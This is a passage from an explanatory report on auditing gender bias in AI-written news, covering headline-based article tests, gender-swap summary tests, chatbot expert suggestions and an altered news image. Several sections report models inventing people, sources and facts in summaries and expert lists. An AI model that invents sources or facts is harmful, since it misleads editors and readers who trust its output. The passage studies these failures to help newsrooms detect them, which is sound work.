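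These topic figures are less reliable than the word figures. The study labelled topics as female separately for each model's articles, so some of the rise could come from differences in labelling. More text about topics such as galleries and daughters also isn't necessarily an improvement for women.

### Asking for a sexist article

Fang and colleagues also tested how the models respond when asked for a biased article. They gave each model the same headlines and told it to write as a journalist who believes in androcentrism, the view that men are central or superior. ChatGPT refused 89% of the time, and the other models never refused.

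The articles that ChatGPT did write were much more biased than its usual ones. Among those whose originals had female words, 64% had a lower share of female words than the original, compared with 57% under the ordinary instruction. Where the share fell, the average drop was 33 percentage points, compared with 24.5 under the ordinary instruction. The share of female topics fell in 60% of articles, up from 26%. Tone changed less, and the difference in how far it fell was not statistically significant.

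The other models' word counts hardly changed, except that the proportion of LLaMA-7B articles that lost female words fell by seven percentage points. The researchers suggest that early models such as Grover and GPT-2 understood biased language too poorly to follow the instruction. ChatGPT was better at following instructions in general, including biased ones.

This is better evidence of bias than the ordinary scores, because both sets of ChatGPT articles went through the same calculation, and a flaw that affects both equally can't explain why one is worse. The comparison still isn't entirely fair, because ChatGPT answered only about 940 of the 8,629 requests, and the subjects of the headlines may have affected which ones it answered. If those headlines included more men's sport than usual, for example, the articles would contain fewer female words anyway. Comparing them with ChatGPT's ordinary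 articles for the same headlines would have removed that doubt.

The 89% refusal rate applies to the early 2023 version of ChatGPT and to prompts that used one rather academic word for sexism. An auditor testing a current model should try several wordings, including some that never mention gender, and examine the articles the model does write as well as count its refusals.

### What the models had to guess

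Fang and colleagues gave the models only the headlines of human-written articles. A headline such as "Argentina Wins the 2022 World Cup, Defeating France" contains almost none of the facts in the article beneath it. The original reporter had interviewed people, or at least knew who they were, while the model had to make up which officials, experts and fans to include. Those choices largely determine the balance of "he" and "she". This weakens Fang and colleagues' argument that using a human headline isolates how the model reports a story from the choice of what to report, which assumes that both writers start from the same facts.

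When a prompt doesn't specify gender, a model is likely to assume men. In *Sports and Women's Sports*, Biester (2025) asked models factual questions about Olympic events that have parallel competitions for men and women. When the question left the gender open, the models were consistently biased against women, although they did not show every kind of bias she measured. A headline about "the Olympic hockey final" is ambiguous in the same way, so a model that writes an article from it may assume the men's final.

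The headline test is therefore a fair approximation of a website that produces articles from headlines alone, but a poor one of a newsroom that gives a model a press release, a transcript or a reporter's notes. If that material names the epidemiologist as Anna Lind, the model can still leave her out or describe her smile, but it doesn't have to supply her gender itself.

Article length also affects the score. The originals averaged 675 words and ChatGPT's versions 292, and a shorter article has fewer gendered words, so its female share varies more by chance. Suppose the original has ten gendered words, four of them female, and the generated version has only two, each with a 40% chance of being female. There is a 36% chance that both words are male, a 48% chance that one is female, and a 16% chance that both are. The female share still averages 40%, as in the original, but the model's score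 is 0.29.

Length alone doesn't explain the differences between models. Grover's articles were nearly twice as long as ChatGPT's, but Grover scored worse. An auditor can still easily control for length by asking for articles as long as the originals.

### Studies that kept the direction

Counting pronouns across all the articles avoids the problem with unsigned scores, because losses and gains for women offset each other. Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024) made such a count in *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, using 13,371 New York Times articles from October 2023 to January 2024. They gave six base models each article's headline and the first three words of its opening paragraph, and let them write up to 200 tokens.

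The human paragraphs contained 1.71 male pronouns for every female one, a female share of 37%. The ratio was between 1.86 and 1.89 for the four LLaMA models, which range from 7 to 65 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the larger models were no more balanced than the smaller ones. Mistral 7B was close to the human figure at 1.74, and Falcon 7B was slightly more balanced than the journalists at 1.64.

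The paper overstates these differences. It reports that LLaMA models used around 15% more male pronouns relative to female ones than people did, and that Falcon reduced the bias by 7.5%, but those percentages are absolute changes in the male-to-female ratio multiplied by 100. Compared with the human ratio of 1.71, the ratio was 8–10% higher for the LLaMA models and about 4% lower for Falcon. The female share of pronouns was about 35% for the LLaMA models and 37% for people.

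A two-point loss is small for one article but would add up if a publisher used such a model for everything. However, Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues point out that the cause may be that the models wrote more sentences with a generic "he", as in "a voter may find that he has moved district", which would raise the male count without removing any women. They tested other differences in the text, such as sentence length, for statistical significance, but not the difference in pronouns.

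In a comparison with television news, generated text did not differ from the human originals in a consistent direction. Nah, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias or Algorithmic Reconstruction?*, trained GPT-2 further on CNN and Fox News transcripts about abortion and immigration, then had it generate text from just the name of the topic. On abortion, the ratio of female to male words was higher in the generated text than in the human transcripts for CNN, but lower for Fox News.

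The CNN result shows why counting female words can mislead. In the human transcripts, "she" made up 8.7% of all gendered words and "woman" 5.8%. In the machine text, "she" fell to 5.3% and "woman" rose to 16.1%. The pronouns in the transcripts mostly referred to politicians such as Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, while the machine text was about women in general. The female share of gendered words therefore rose while individual women became less prominent. Fang and colleagues count "she" and "woman" equally, so their method would have shown this change as a gain for women.

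Nah and colleagues also had three graduate students read the texts for bias. The students found bias against women in 17% of CNN's human transcripts and 19% of the machine versions. For Fox News, the figures were 14% and 13%. Neither difference was statistically significant, though with about 500 texts in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

The students' judgments of what counted as bias are a bigger concern. One of the study's examples is a passage about why killing a pregnant woman leads to two murder charges when abortion leads to none. That is an argument against abortion, and readers will disagree about whether it is also biased against women. A count that includes such passages partly measures how much of the text opposed abortion. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that GPT-2 reproduced the slant of its source material without adding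 to it, but it provides little evidence about how a model portrays a female scientist or minister.

*A Feminist Analysis of Gender Bias* (2025), a small master's thesis study of newer chatbots, found that generated articles were generally less biased than human ones, though both contained some bias. It used Euronews articles about the 2022 men's World Cup in Qatar to generate similar ones with ChatGPT, Perplexity and DeepAI. The generated articles also included more diverse voices and explained more about how inequality could harm people. The thesis is a close reading of coverage of one event, so it can't show how common bias is in either kind of article. An editor would also need to check that the extra voices belonged to real people, since models can invent sources.

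### Languages that mark gender

All these word counts are for English. In French, *les étudiants* can mean a group of male students or a mixed group. The second use, called a masculine generic, is grammatically correct, but in experiments it tended to make French and German speakers picture men.

*Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) measured how often six models wrote masculine generics in answers to general questions in French. The models, which included GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral Small 3, date from 2024 and early 2025. At least one masculine generic appeared in 28% of answers when the question contained none, and in 79% when the question contained one.

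The figure is low partly because some answers didn't mention people at all. Of the answers that did, roughly 70–75% contained a masculine generic. Forms that name both genders, such as *il ou elle* ("he or she"), were rare, and the models more often used neutral nouns such as *personne* ("person").

Whether the models used more masculine generics than people did depends on how they are counted. Doyen and Todirascu compared the models with two collections of human answers. In the first collection, a smaller proportion of answers contained a masculine generic than for any of the models. The second had about as many such answers as the models did. But masculine generics made up 65% of all nouns referring to people in the first collection, compared with 54–59% for the models.

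The 79% figure comes from everyday questions, not news, but it is a warning for newsrooms that use AI to rewrite or summarise French copy. If the source uses *les chercheurs* ("the researchers"), the model will probably keep the masculine form, and comparing its text with the original will show no change. Translating from English is riskier, because the model has to choose a gender or find wording that avoids one.

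Spanish raises the same problem. *Detecting and Reducing Gender Bias in Spanish Texts* found that ChatGPT and Mistral's chatbot showed relatively little bias in the roles they gave to women and men, but more in their choice between masculine and inclusive wording. An auditor working in either language should count role bias and wording bias separately. Using a masculine plural for nurses is a different fault from changing a female surgeon into a man, and a publisher whose style guide prescribes masculine generics may not consider the plural a fault.

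### Repeating the test on current models

Nobody appears to have published the headline test on newer systems, apart from a 2024 repeat with GPT-4o and a Mistral model. There are no results for any model released in 2025 or 2026. ChatGPT's score of 0.15 is for a product that OpenAI launched in November 2022 and has replaced many times since, so an audit shouldn't present the score as a fact about ChatGPT today.

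The most similar recent test is Kazemi and colleagues' September 2026 study of scripts and other media. The shift towards men was significant for six of the eight models tested. Outside the US, it appeared mainly in local languages, which is a reason to repeat the headline test in those languages as well as English. But the results can't replace a news test, because scriptwriters, unlike reporters, can invent the main character.

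A publisher could run a better version of the test on its own material. The model should get what a reporter would give it, such as notes or a press release, and write an article as long as the original. The auditor should count named people as well as pronouns, keep the originals that mention no women, and report both the signed and unsigned differences for each subject.

The test also needs a baseline for ordinary variation. Running the same model twice on the same material and comparing the outputs shows how much of the unsigned score is due to chance. If two runs differ by 12 points on average, chance could account for most of a 15-point difference from the human original. Where two of the publisher's reporters have covered the same event, the difference between their articles is an even better baseline, because it shows how much two competent people vary.

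The number of articles matters more than the original study might suggest, because individual articles vary so much. Judging from the spread in ChatGPT's results, an auditor would need about 800 usable pairs to measure the signed difference to within two points. Only 42% of ChatGPT's pairs were usable in the original test, so getting 800 would take nearly 2,000 headlines. Counting names as well as pronouns would make more pairs usable and reduce the number of headlines needed. With only 50 usable pairs, the margin of error would be about eight points, and an auditor could miss even a loss as large as Grover's.

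## Testing summaries by changing a person's gender

Summaries and rewrites are well suited to a gender-swap test because the source text already establishes who spoke, what they do and their gender. When a model writes an article from a headline alone, it has to make up most of the people in it. To run the test on summaries, a researcher can change "epidemiologist Anna Lind" to "epidemiologist Adam Lind" and keep all the other facts the same. If the model names Adam more often than Anna over many such pairs, it is reacting to gender.

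### Why unaltered articles mislead

Counting the men and women in summaries of real articles fails as a test of bias because the articles themselves are unbalanced. *Bias in News Summarization* (Steen and Markert, 2023) showed this in two collections of articles that researchers often use to test summaries, one from CNN and the Daily Mail and one from the BBC. Male words such as "he" and "father" made up 62% of the gendered words in the first collection and 74% in the second. The subjects also differed, with words such as "league", "season" and "club" typical of articles that mentioned men more, and "husband" and "children" typical of articles that mentioned women more.

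The researchers then scored four simple summarising programs whose behaviour they knew in advance. One picked three sentences at random, and another copied the first three. A third ignored gender but took six sentences from sport articles and only one from family articles. The fourth was deliberately sexist. It chose the sentences with the most male words from sport articles and those with the most female words from family articles.

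On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, when the standard was equal numbers, the sexist program scored 0.02, the best of the four (zero means no bias), and the random program scored 0.15. When the standard was the source articles, the random program scored 0.02, but the program that looked only at the subject (0.14) still scored worse than the sexist one (0.10). Swapping genders solves this problem because every article about football or family then exists in both a male and a female version.

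### How the swap works

Steen and Markert started with 683 articles from the Wall Street Journal and the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which annotators had already marked the people and the words that refer to them. A program used those marks to replace first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms". It did not change last names, and it drew the new first names from a list of common American names so that the result would not depend on any single name.

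The researchers made 20 versions of each article for each of two designs, which came to 13,660 versions per design. In the mixed design, half the people in an article were men and half were women, and every version had a counterpart with the genders reversed. In the uniform design, everyone in an article had the same gender.

The mixed versions show whom the model keeps when men and women compete for space. The score compares the odds of being named, meaning the chance that the summary names a person divided by the chance that it doesn't:

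*inclusion score* = (odds for the gender named more often ÷ odds for the other gender) − 1

If a model names men 60% of the time (odds of 1.5) and women 50% of the time (odds of 1), it scores 0.5. The score has no plus or minus sign, so it doesn't show which gender the model names more often.

The researchers also used the same summaries to study people the model added who weren't in the article. The article gave no baseline for these people's gender, so the researchers compared them with an equal split of men and women. They worked out each person's gender from Wikipedia or, failing that, from US census data on first names.

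The researchers used the uniform versions to test whether a program could tell summaries of the male and female versions apart. They first replaced all names and pronouns with neutral ones, because the originals would reveal the gender. The program then checked whether each summary was more like the other summaries of the same version of the article or those of the opposite-gender version. Guessing would be right half the time. A higher score doesn't prove that the differences are harmful, but an auditor can use it to choose which summaries to read.

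### What the older models did

The study covered seven models, all from 2023 or earlier, so its results describe an older generation of models. Four were versions of BART and Pegasus, two specialised summarising programs, which their developers had trained on either the CNN and Daily Mail articles or the BBC ones. The other three were Llama 2 chat models of different sizes.

None of the seven models clearly favored men or women in whom it named. Their inclusion scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.04, and at 0.04 a model that named men half the time would name women 49% of the time. To check that the test could detect bias, the researchers told the middle-sized Llama 2 model to focus on the women in the text, and its score rose from 0.04 to 0.71.

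This result is reassuring only for summaries of single news articles. Such articles usually put the most important people near the top, so a model can do well by following that order. Steen and Markert warn that bias might appear when it is harder to choose what to include, as when a model combines several articles into one summary.

Of the people the models added to their summaries whose gender the researchers could identify, 81% to 94% were male. Many were real figures from the period, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, and in some cases the model had restored a name the researchers had changed. The high male share therefore partly reflects the test itself and the politics of the time. BART and Pegasus made a worse mistake by crediting articles to CNN or BBC contributors, mostly men, who had not written them. Added people made up about half of everyone named by BART's BBC version, but only 1–3%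 of those named by the Llama 2 models.

BART's BBC version also produced the summaries that differed most by gender, and the program identified the gender correctly 62% of the time. The researchers read these summaries and found that the model drew attention to women's gender when reporting appointments to powerful positions. It wrote "first woman" 12 times and "first female" 11 times, but "first man" only once and "first male" never. One summary described Melissa Levin as the first female executive of her company, which the article did not say.

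Such phrases were rare among the thousands of summaries, and no other model showed the pattern. But a count of names would miss them, because the summary still names the woman. The phrases are factual errors, and they also present a woman in charge as unusual.

*On-Device Foundational Biases* (AI Forensics, 2026) found a similar pattern for ethnicity when it tested Apple Intelligence, the AI system on Apple's devices, on 200 generated news stories. Apple's summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time for White people and over 80% of the time for Hispanic or Asian people.

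To test for gender bias, AI Forensics used 70,000 workplace scenarios in which a pronoun could refer to more than one person. In 77% of cases the summary tied the pronoun to a specific profession, although the text was ambiguous, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes. Choosing at random between two professions would have given about 50%.

### The 2025 rerun on newer models

In October 2025, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues repeated Steen and Markert's test in *HALF* as part of a broader evaluation of bias in nine uses of AI. They asked eight models from 2024 and 2025 for one-sentence summaries of one male and one female version of each of the 683 articles. A higher overall score is better, but the three measures it is based on are better when lower.

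| Rank and model | Overall score | Inclusion | Gendered words | Invented people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.259 |
| 2. DeepSeek V3 | 0.64 | 0.020 | 0.046 | 0.289 |
| 3. Llama 3.2 1B | 0.57 | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.379 |
| 4. GPT-4.1 mini | 0.54 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.450 |
| 5. Llama 3.1 8B | 0.49 | 0.026 | 0.046 | 0.421 |
| 6. Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.43 | 0.048 | 0.012 | 0.500 |
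| 7. o4-mini | 0.37 | 0.088 | 0.076 | 0.314 |
| 8. GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.056 | 0.126 | 0.375 |

The overall score compares the eight models with each other. For each measure, the researchers calculated how many standard deviations (*z*) a model was above or below the average of the eight, and converted this to a score of 1 ÷ (1 + e^*z*). They then averaged the three results. A model that is average on every measure gets 0.5, whether that average is good or bad, and adding a ninth model would change all the other scores. Llama 3.2 3B's score of 0.75 therefore means that it did better than most of the other seven, not that 75% of its summaries were fair.

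The differences in inclusion are small, and chance could explain much of the ranking on this measure. Even o4-mini's score of 0.088, the worst of the eight, is equivalent to naming one gender 50% of the time and the other 52%. Mekky and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores. Steen and Markert used ten times as many versions of each article, and one of their models still had a margin of error running from 0.00 to 0.11.

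Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.500 for invented people, the highest possible bias score. This means that all the invented people whose gender the program could identify had the same gender. The score doesn't show how many there were, and there may have been few, because a one-sentence summary has little room for extra people. If a model invented only four people and chose their genders by coin toss, it would score 0.500 one time in eight.

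GPT-4.1's score for gendered words, 0.126, stands out more, because none of the seven older models scored above 0.07. By Steen and Markert's definition, it means that the balance of male and female words in the summaries was 12.6 percentage points away from that in the articles. This measure is also unsigned, so it does not show whether the share of female words rose or fell.

An editor choosing between these models should give the ranking little weight. Mekky and colleagues also rate news summaries as a mild risk, with a third of the weight of medical or legal uses, partly because readers can usually check the original. But the Reuters Institute's survey suggests that more than half of people who get news from chatbots don't regularly check.

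### Judging a result

An auditor can avoid composite scores by checking whether each summary in a pair names the article's main person. Suppose that in 643 of 683 pairs, the summaries name both the man and the woman, or neither. Of the other 40 pairs, 28 name only the man and 12 name only the woman.

If gender made no difference, each of the 40 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact sign test gives the probability that 40 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 28 to 12, in either direction:

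*p* = 2 × [C(40,0) + C(40,1) + … + C(40,12)] ÷ 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.017

Here C(40,*k*) is the number of ways to get exactly *k* heads in 40 tosses. A *p* of about 0.02 means chance alone would produce a split this uneven roughly one time in 60, so the result is good evidence that the model favours men.

That calculation ignores the 643 matching pairs, but the size of the effect depends on them. The summaries left out only the woman in 16 more pairs than they left out only the man, which is 2.3% of all 683 pairs. Allowing for chance in how the 40 pairs split, the true figure could be between about 0.4% and 3.9%. At 2.3%, if a publisher ran 1,000 summaries of stories about women, about 23 more of them would leave out the main person than if the stories were about men.

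The same 70–30 split is much weaker evidence when fewer pairs differ.

| Pairs that differ | Against the woman | Against the man | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 28 | 12 | 0.017 |
| 30 | 21 | 9 | 0.043 |
| 20 | 14 | 6 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 0.34 |

At the usual cutoff of 0.05, the results for 20 and 10 pairs are inconclusive and don't show that the model is fair. An auditor who tested only 100 articles would expect about six pairs to differ. A 5–1 split among those six gives a *p* of 0.22, and only a 6–0 split would fall below the cutoff, at 0.03.

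The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. Twenty versions of one article provide less evidence than 20 different articles, because whatever makes the model drop the woman from one version probably affects the others. The auditor should choose the main measure in advance. Anyone who tests 20 measures on an unbiased model can expect about one p-value below 0.05 by chance.

### Separating gender from randomness

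A model's ordinary randomness makes more pairs differ, but it doesn't favour men or women, so the sign test still works. But the total of 40, like the unsigned score in the headline test, means little without a baseline from running identical articles twice. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) describes running the summaries twice for this reason, and masking words that revealed a person's demographic group before comparing the summaries.

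A study of fake-news detection shows why the rerun matters. *Unequal Verdicts* (Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, August 2026) asked six models from 2024 and 2025 to judge whether 8,243 statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact were true. It gave the speaker's job in neutral, male and female forms, such as "assembly member", "assemblyman" and "assemblywoman". Depending on the model, the male and female versions got different verdicts for 6.5% to 23.6% of statements.

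The researchers attribute these changes to gender alone, but they don't report how often the verdict changed when the text stayed the same. Llama 3.2 3B, the least stable model, changed its verdict at about the same rate, 23%, whichever two versions they compared, which is what randomness would produce.

The signed differences are better evidence. Gemma 3 and the two Llama models labeled statements false more often when the speaker was a man, by 2.2 or 2.3 percentage points. Phi-4 and Qwen 3 did so more often when the speaker was a woman, by less than one point, and GPT-4.1 mini showed no significant difference. The study therefore doesn't support a general claim that AI fact-checkers are more likely to label women's statements false.

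In GPT-4.1 mini's results, the presence of a gender label also seems to have mattered more than which gender it was. The neutral version alone got a different result for 7.4% of statements, compared with 3.0% for the male version alone and 3.5% for the female version alone. Few journalists would write "male judge", so the model may have been reacting to the unusual wording. Changing first names instead, as Steen and Markert did, avoids this problem.

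An audit of career advice also used names. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, October 2026) reported on 80,000 requests to four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The job candidates had the same qualifications and experience, and only their first names and pronouns differed. All four models set lower salary targets for women, by between $1,594 (Llama) and $15,915 (Claude).

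The models also ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate. They placed remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation help higher for men, although no candidate had mentioned a family.

The salary gap shows only that models in use in 2026 still respond differently when nothing but gender changes. We can't use it to predict how often these models would leave a woman out of a news summary, because an adviser has to choose a salary figure, while a summariser works from facts in an article.

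### How summaries describe people

A model can name men and women equally often and still describe them differently. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, swapped the genders in the care records of 617 older people in London and had two 2024 models summarise both versions. Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any measure. Google's Gemma wrote more about men's physical and mental health, used more direct language for men, and played down women's needs more often. The study covered only care records, but a model that tones down a woman's illness there could do the same in a news article about a patient.

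The test closest to a newspaper profile or obituary is *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, April 2026), which used life-story interviews with 154 Americans. Three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B, summarised each story and listed the speaker's core values. The researchers compared summaries of the same story with and without a sentence in the prompt stating the speaker's actual race and gender, rather than swapping anyone's gender.

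Adding that sentence made Llama 3.1 8B list "hard work" more often for white men and less often for white women. All three models became less likely to list personal growth or self-awareness for Black men. The story had not changed, so the added sentence must have caused these shifts, but this comparison can't separate the effect of gender from that of race.

Three psychology researchers also read eight of the interviews in full and judged the summaries written without the label. They found gender stereotypes in 25–33% of the summaries of men's stories, depending on the model, compared with 8–12% for women's. Subbiah and colleagues had expected more stereotypes about women. With only eight interviews, a few unusual life stories could have produced the difference.

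The readers also noticed serious omissions. One woman spoke at length about being molested as a child, and the summary did not mention it. The researchers suspect that safety training made the models avoid the subject. If so, a gender-swap test might not detect the omission, because the models could leave the abuse out of a man's story too.

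## Checking suggested experts and generated pictures

A model that summarises an article can only keep or drop the people already in it. But when a reporter asks a chatbot for an expert to explain a flood, the model can name anyone, and it may leave out the best-qualified woman in the region. Women already make up only about a quarter of the experts in the news. Generated pictures need a separate check, because a story can quote a woman at length and still run beside an image that changes her age or clothes.

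### Whom models recommend

Most of the evidence on expert suggestions concerns scientists, because publication records show which scientists exist and what they work on. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six open models, including Llama 3.1 and Mixtral, to recommend physicists three times a day for a month ending in January 2025. They checked the recommended names against those of authors published in American Physical Society (APS) journals, and estimated gender from names.

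All six models favoured senior, productive and highly cited physicists. US-based scholars made up 30% of APS authors but more than half of the people the models named.

The gender results are less clear. On average, the balance of men and women roughly followed the pool, which is mostly male. But when the researchers asked for the five most influential physicists, four of the six models named only men throughout the month. One all-male list is weak evidence of bias. Women are 14% of authors in condensed matter and materials physics, the largest APS subfield, so five names picked at random from it would all be men 47% of the time. Repeating the request adds little evidence if the model keeps returning the same people. Still, a reporter who relied on one of those four models for a top five would have found no women.

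Other studies of gender disagree. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) tested three models on suggesting research papers and reports that the gender balance of the authors almost matched the real one. *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs* tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, using data on 100,000 physicists, and found that the models recognised too few of the women.

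### Accuracy against representation

Two members of Barolo's team, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), then built a larger test called LLMScholarBench. They used it on 22 models between October 2025 and January 2026, again with physics as the subject, and reported the results in a second *Whose Name Comes Up?* paper. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, but no version of Claude. The only OpenAI models were the open gpt-oss models.

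Depending on the model, 63% to 93% of the suggested people matched a real APS author. The check was lenient, since anyone in the database with a similar enough name counted as a match. When the researchers asked for people in a particular subfield, only 37% to 65% of the suggestions fitted it.

The benchmark's main score for representation, called parity, measures how closely a list resembles the pool of APS authors. With only two groups, the formula is:

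*parity* = 1 − | women's share of the list − women's share of the pool |

A separate diversity score is highest when the groups are equal in size. If women are 20% of the pool and a model names ten people, a list of five women and five men gets the highest diversity score, although a list proportional to the pool would include two women.

| Women among the ten names | Parity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
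| 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0 |

The 22 models scored between 0.54 and 0.70 for gender parity. These scores don't show which gender the lists favoured, because parity is unsigned. A list with no women gets the same score as a list with four women, and a better score than an evenly split list.

Espín-Noboa and Méndez also varied the instructions in requests for 100 physicists. Asking for a balance of men and women made the lists more diverse but less accurate, and hardly changed gender parity. Accuracy was lowest when they asked for women only and stayed high when they asked for men only. The women-only lists also scored worst on parity, inevitably, because a list of women can't resemble a pool that is mostly men.

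The drop in accuracy is a problem for a newsroom that wants to quote more women. Models may have learned about fewer female physicists, as the recognition study suggests. Some of the names counted as errors may also belong to real women who never published in an APS journal. And a reporter needs far fewer than 100 names, so a request for five women might be much easier to get right.

The researchers also tested web search, but only on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. They write in their abstract that search mainly improved technical quality, but their detailed results are mixed. Accuracy barely changed, the models more often failed to return a usable list, and gender diversity fell. The researchers suggest that search favours people who are prominent online, who tend to be senior or based in richer countries. Combining search with a request for diversity gave more balanced lists than search alone,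 but lowered accuracy further.

A model that uses search also has to choose among the results. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) gave models lists of papers that differed only in the authors' gender. GPT-4o chose too many papers by men even when men were the minority, while Claude models mostly favoured whichever gender had more papers on the list. Balanced search results therefore don't guarantee that a model will suggest a balanced set of experts.

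Espín-Noboa and Méndez conclude that no setting improved accuracy and parity together, but they scored lists that nobody had corrected. With some extra work, a reporter who asks for eight women, looks them all up and phones the five who are qualified can have both accuracy and parity.

### Running the check on a local topic

Suppose a regional newspaper wants to check which experts its chatbot suggests for stories on river flooding. The editor first needs a pool of people competent to answer a reporter's questions. A good start is researchers who work in the region and have recently published on flooding, whom the editor can find through OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research that lists authors and their institutions. OpenAlex will miss most of the water authority's engineers and the council's emergency planners, so the editor should add them from staff lists and professional registers.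 The newspaper's own archive is a poor source because it only shows whom reporters have consulted before.

Any pool will have gaps. *Who Gets Named* (2026) reports that a fixed roster captured only 0.5% of the naming by models that draw on outside sources. If the chatbot suggests someone outside the pool, the editor should look that person up before calling the suggestion an error.

The editor then asks the question as a reporter would, in a new chat each time. The wording matters. In a third *Whose Name Comes Up?* paper, Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) sent 928,800 requests to 43 models across six disciplines. Telling the model the user's country changed whom it named, but switching between English, Spanish and German made almost no difference. Asking for ten names instead of one cut the share of people in the right field by about 42 percentage points, so the editor should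 ask for as many names as reporters usually do.

They found that the suggested experts were about 30 percentage points less likely to work in the stated country when it was Ecuador than when it was Germany. A local newspaper outside the richest countries may find that many of its chatbot's "local" experts live elsewhere.

The editor should check that each person exists, works on flooding and is based in the area. Models tend to reuse the same invented names, and *The Ghost Couple* (2026) cites an observation that Claude often names fictional professionals "Dr. Sarah Chen". An invented woman would improve the gender balance of the chatbot's suggestions, so the count should include only people who pass the check.

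Suppose the pool has 60 people, 24 of them women (40%). The editor asks the chatbot for five names, 40 times, and 180 of the 200 suggestions pass the check. Only 27 of the 180 (15%) name women. But the chatbot often repeats names, so the 180 suggestions cover just 12 different people, two of them women.

The 15% figure shows what reporters would see, which is reason enough to act. But a sample of 12 people is limited evidence that the chatbot favours men, because 12 people picked at random from this pool would include two or fewer women about 6% of the time. The editor should repeat the test on several other topics before blaming the model.

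The pool also has to fit the request. If the prompt asked for "leading" experts, and only five of the 20 senior people in the pool are women, the matching standard is 25% women. Part of the gap then comes from the newspaper's own wording. An editor aiming for equal numbers can drop the word "leading" and call any of the 24 women in the pool.

### How pictures change women's age

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. The largest set was 657,035 Google images for 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "banker". Coders judged the women in these images to be younger than the men on average. The gap also appeared in photographs of celebrities whose real ages were known, so the coders' own stereotyping cannot fully explain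 it. Women were 6.5 years younger than men in the IMDb pictures and 3.3 years younger in the Wikipedia ones.

One set of about 13,000 images came from Google News, and software classified the women in it as younger too. This is the study's closest evidence on journalism, but the collection dates from 2008.

The researchers compared the Google images with US census data to see whether women in these jobs really are younger. The census had no figures on age by gender for individual occupations, so they compared whole industries. In sales, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but the images showed men as older. The images also reversed the real pattern in production and service work. In management, the images showed men as older than women by a wider gap than the census did in any year.

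The paper also reports that the age gap is largest in occupations with high status and pay. The correlations behind this claim are 0.11 or lower, so status and pay explain about 1% of the variation in the gap between occupations. An auditor shouldn't expect a much larger age gap in pictures of judges than in pictures of cleaners.

In an experiment, 459 people in the US searched Google either for pictures of occupations or for unrelated things such as apples. They then estimated the average age of people in those occupations. For the same occupation, participants who had chosen a picture of a woman gave an age 5.5 years lower than those who had chosen a picture of a man.

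That figure probably overstates the effect of the pictures, because participants chose their own and may have picked ones that matched what they already believed. People who had seen no pictures of workers gave ages 2.15 years lower for occupations they associated with women. Searching for pictures widened that gap by 0.84 years, which is a better estimate of the pictures' effect.

The study also looked for the same pattern in text. In GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, the social categories most strongly associated with men were also most strongly associated with older age, and eight other language models showed similar patterns. The researchers then had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini in June 2024, write nearly 40,000 CVs for 54 occupations. When they gave it a woman's name, the applicant was on average 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less experience than when they gave it a man's name.

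ChatGPT then scored the CVs out of 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women, although young women scored higher than young men. The extra benefit for men was about 0.04 points per year of age, or 0.8 over 20 years, which would matter only in a close ranking. The missing experience is a greater concern for a newsroom, because a model that filled the gaps in a news profile the same way would make a female expert look less qualified than a man with the same job.

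### The Nine News picture

In January 2024, the Australian broadcaster Nine News showed an altered picture of Georgie Purcell, a member of Victoria's state parliament, in a story about duck hunting. The edit enlarged her breasts and put her in a top that exposed her midriff. She had been wearing a dress, according to Thomson's *Nine was slammed for ‘AI editing’ a Victorian MP’s dress* (2024). Purcell said she couldn't imagine this happening to a male MP, according to Newshub's *Channel Nine apologises to Australian MP Georgie Purcell after airing altered image* (2024).

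Nine apologised, and Purcell accepted. Nine's news director, Hugh Nailon, said the graphics department had found the picture online and resized it to fit, and that automation in Adobe's Photoshop had altered it. The network said no staff member was responsible for the changes. The New Daily's *Adobe casts doubt on Nine’s photo-editing excuse* (2024) reports that Adobe disputed this, saying any changes "would have required human intervention and approval".

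The two accounts can be reconciled, because Photoshop may have generated the bare midriff unprompted and an employee may then have accepted the result without looking closely. Nine's account implies that its staff aired the picture without comparing it with the original, and Adobe's implies that someone also approved the edit. Either way, a person in the process could have stopped the picture but missed the change or let it through. Neither account shows that anyone intended to sexualise Purcell.

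The case also can't show whether the software would have treated a man differently. PetaPixel's *News Station Blames Photoshop for ‘Sexist’ Edit of Female Politician* (2024) notes that Victoria's premier, Jacinta Allan, appeared in the same graphic, apparently unedited. But Allan is also a woman, and her photograph may not have needed extending.

### Testing an image tool

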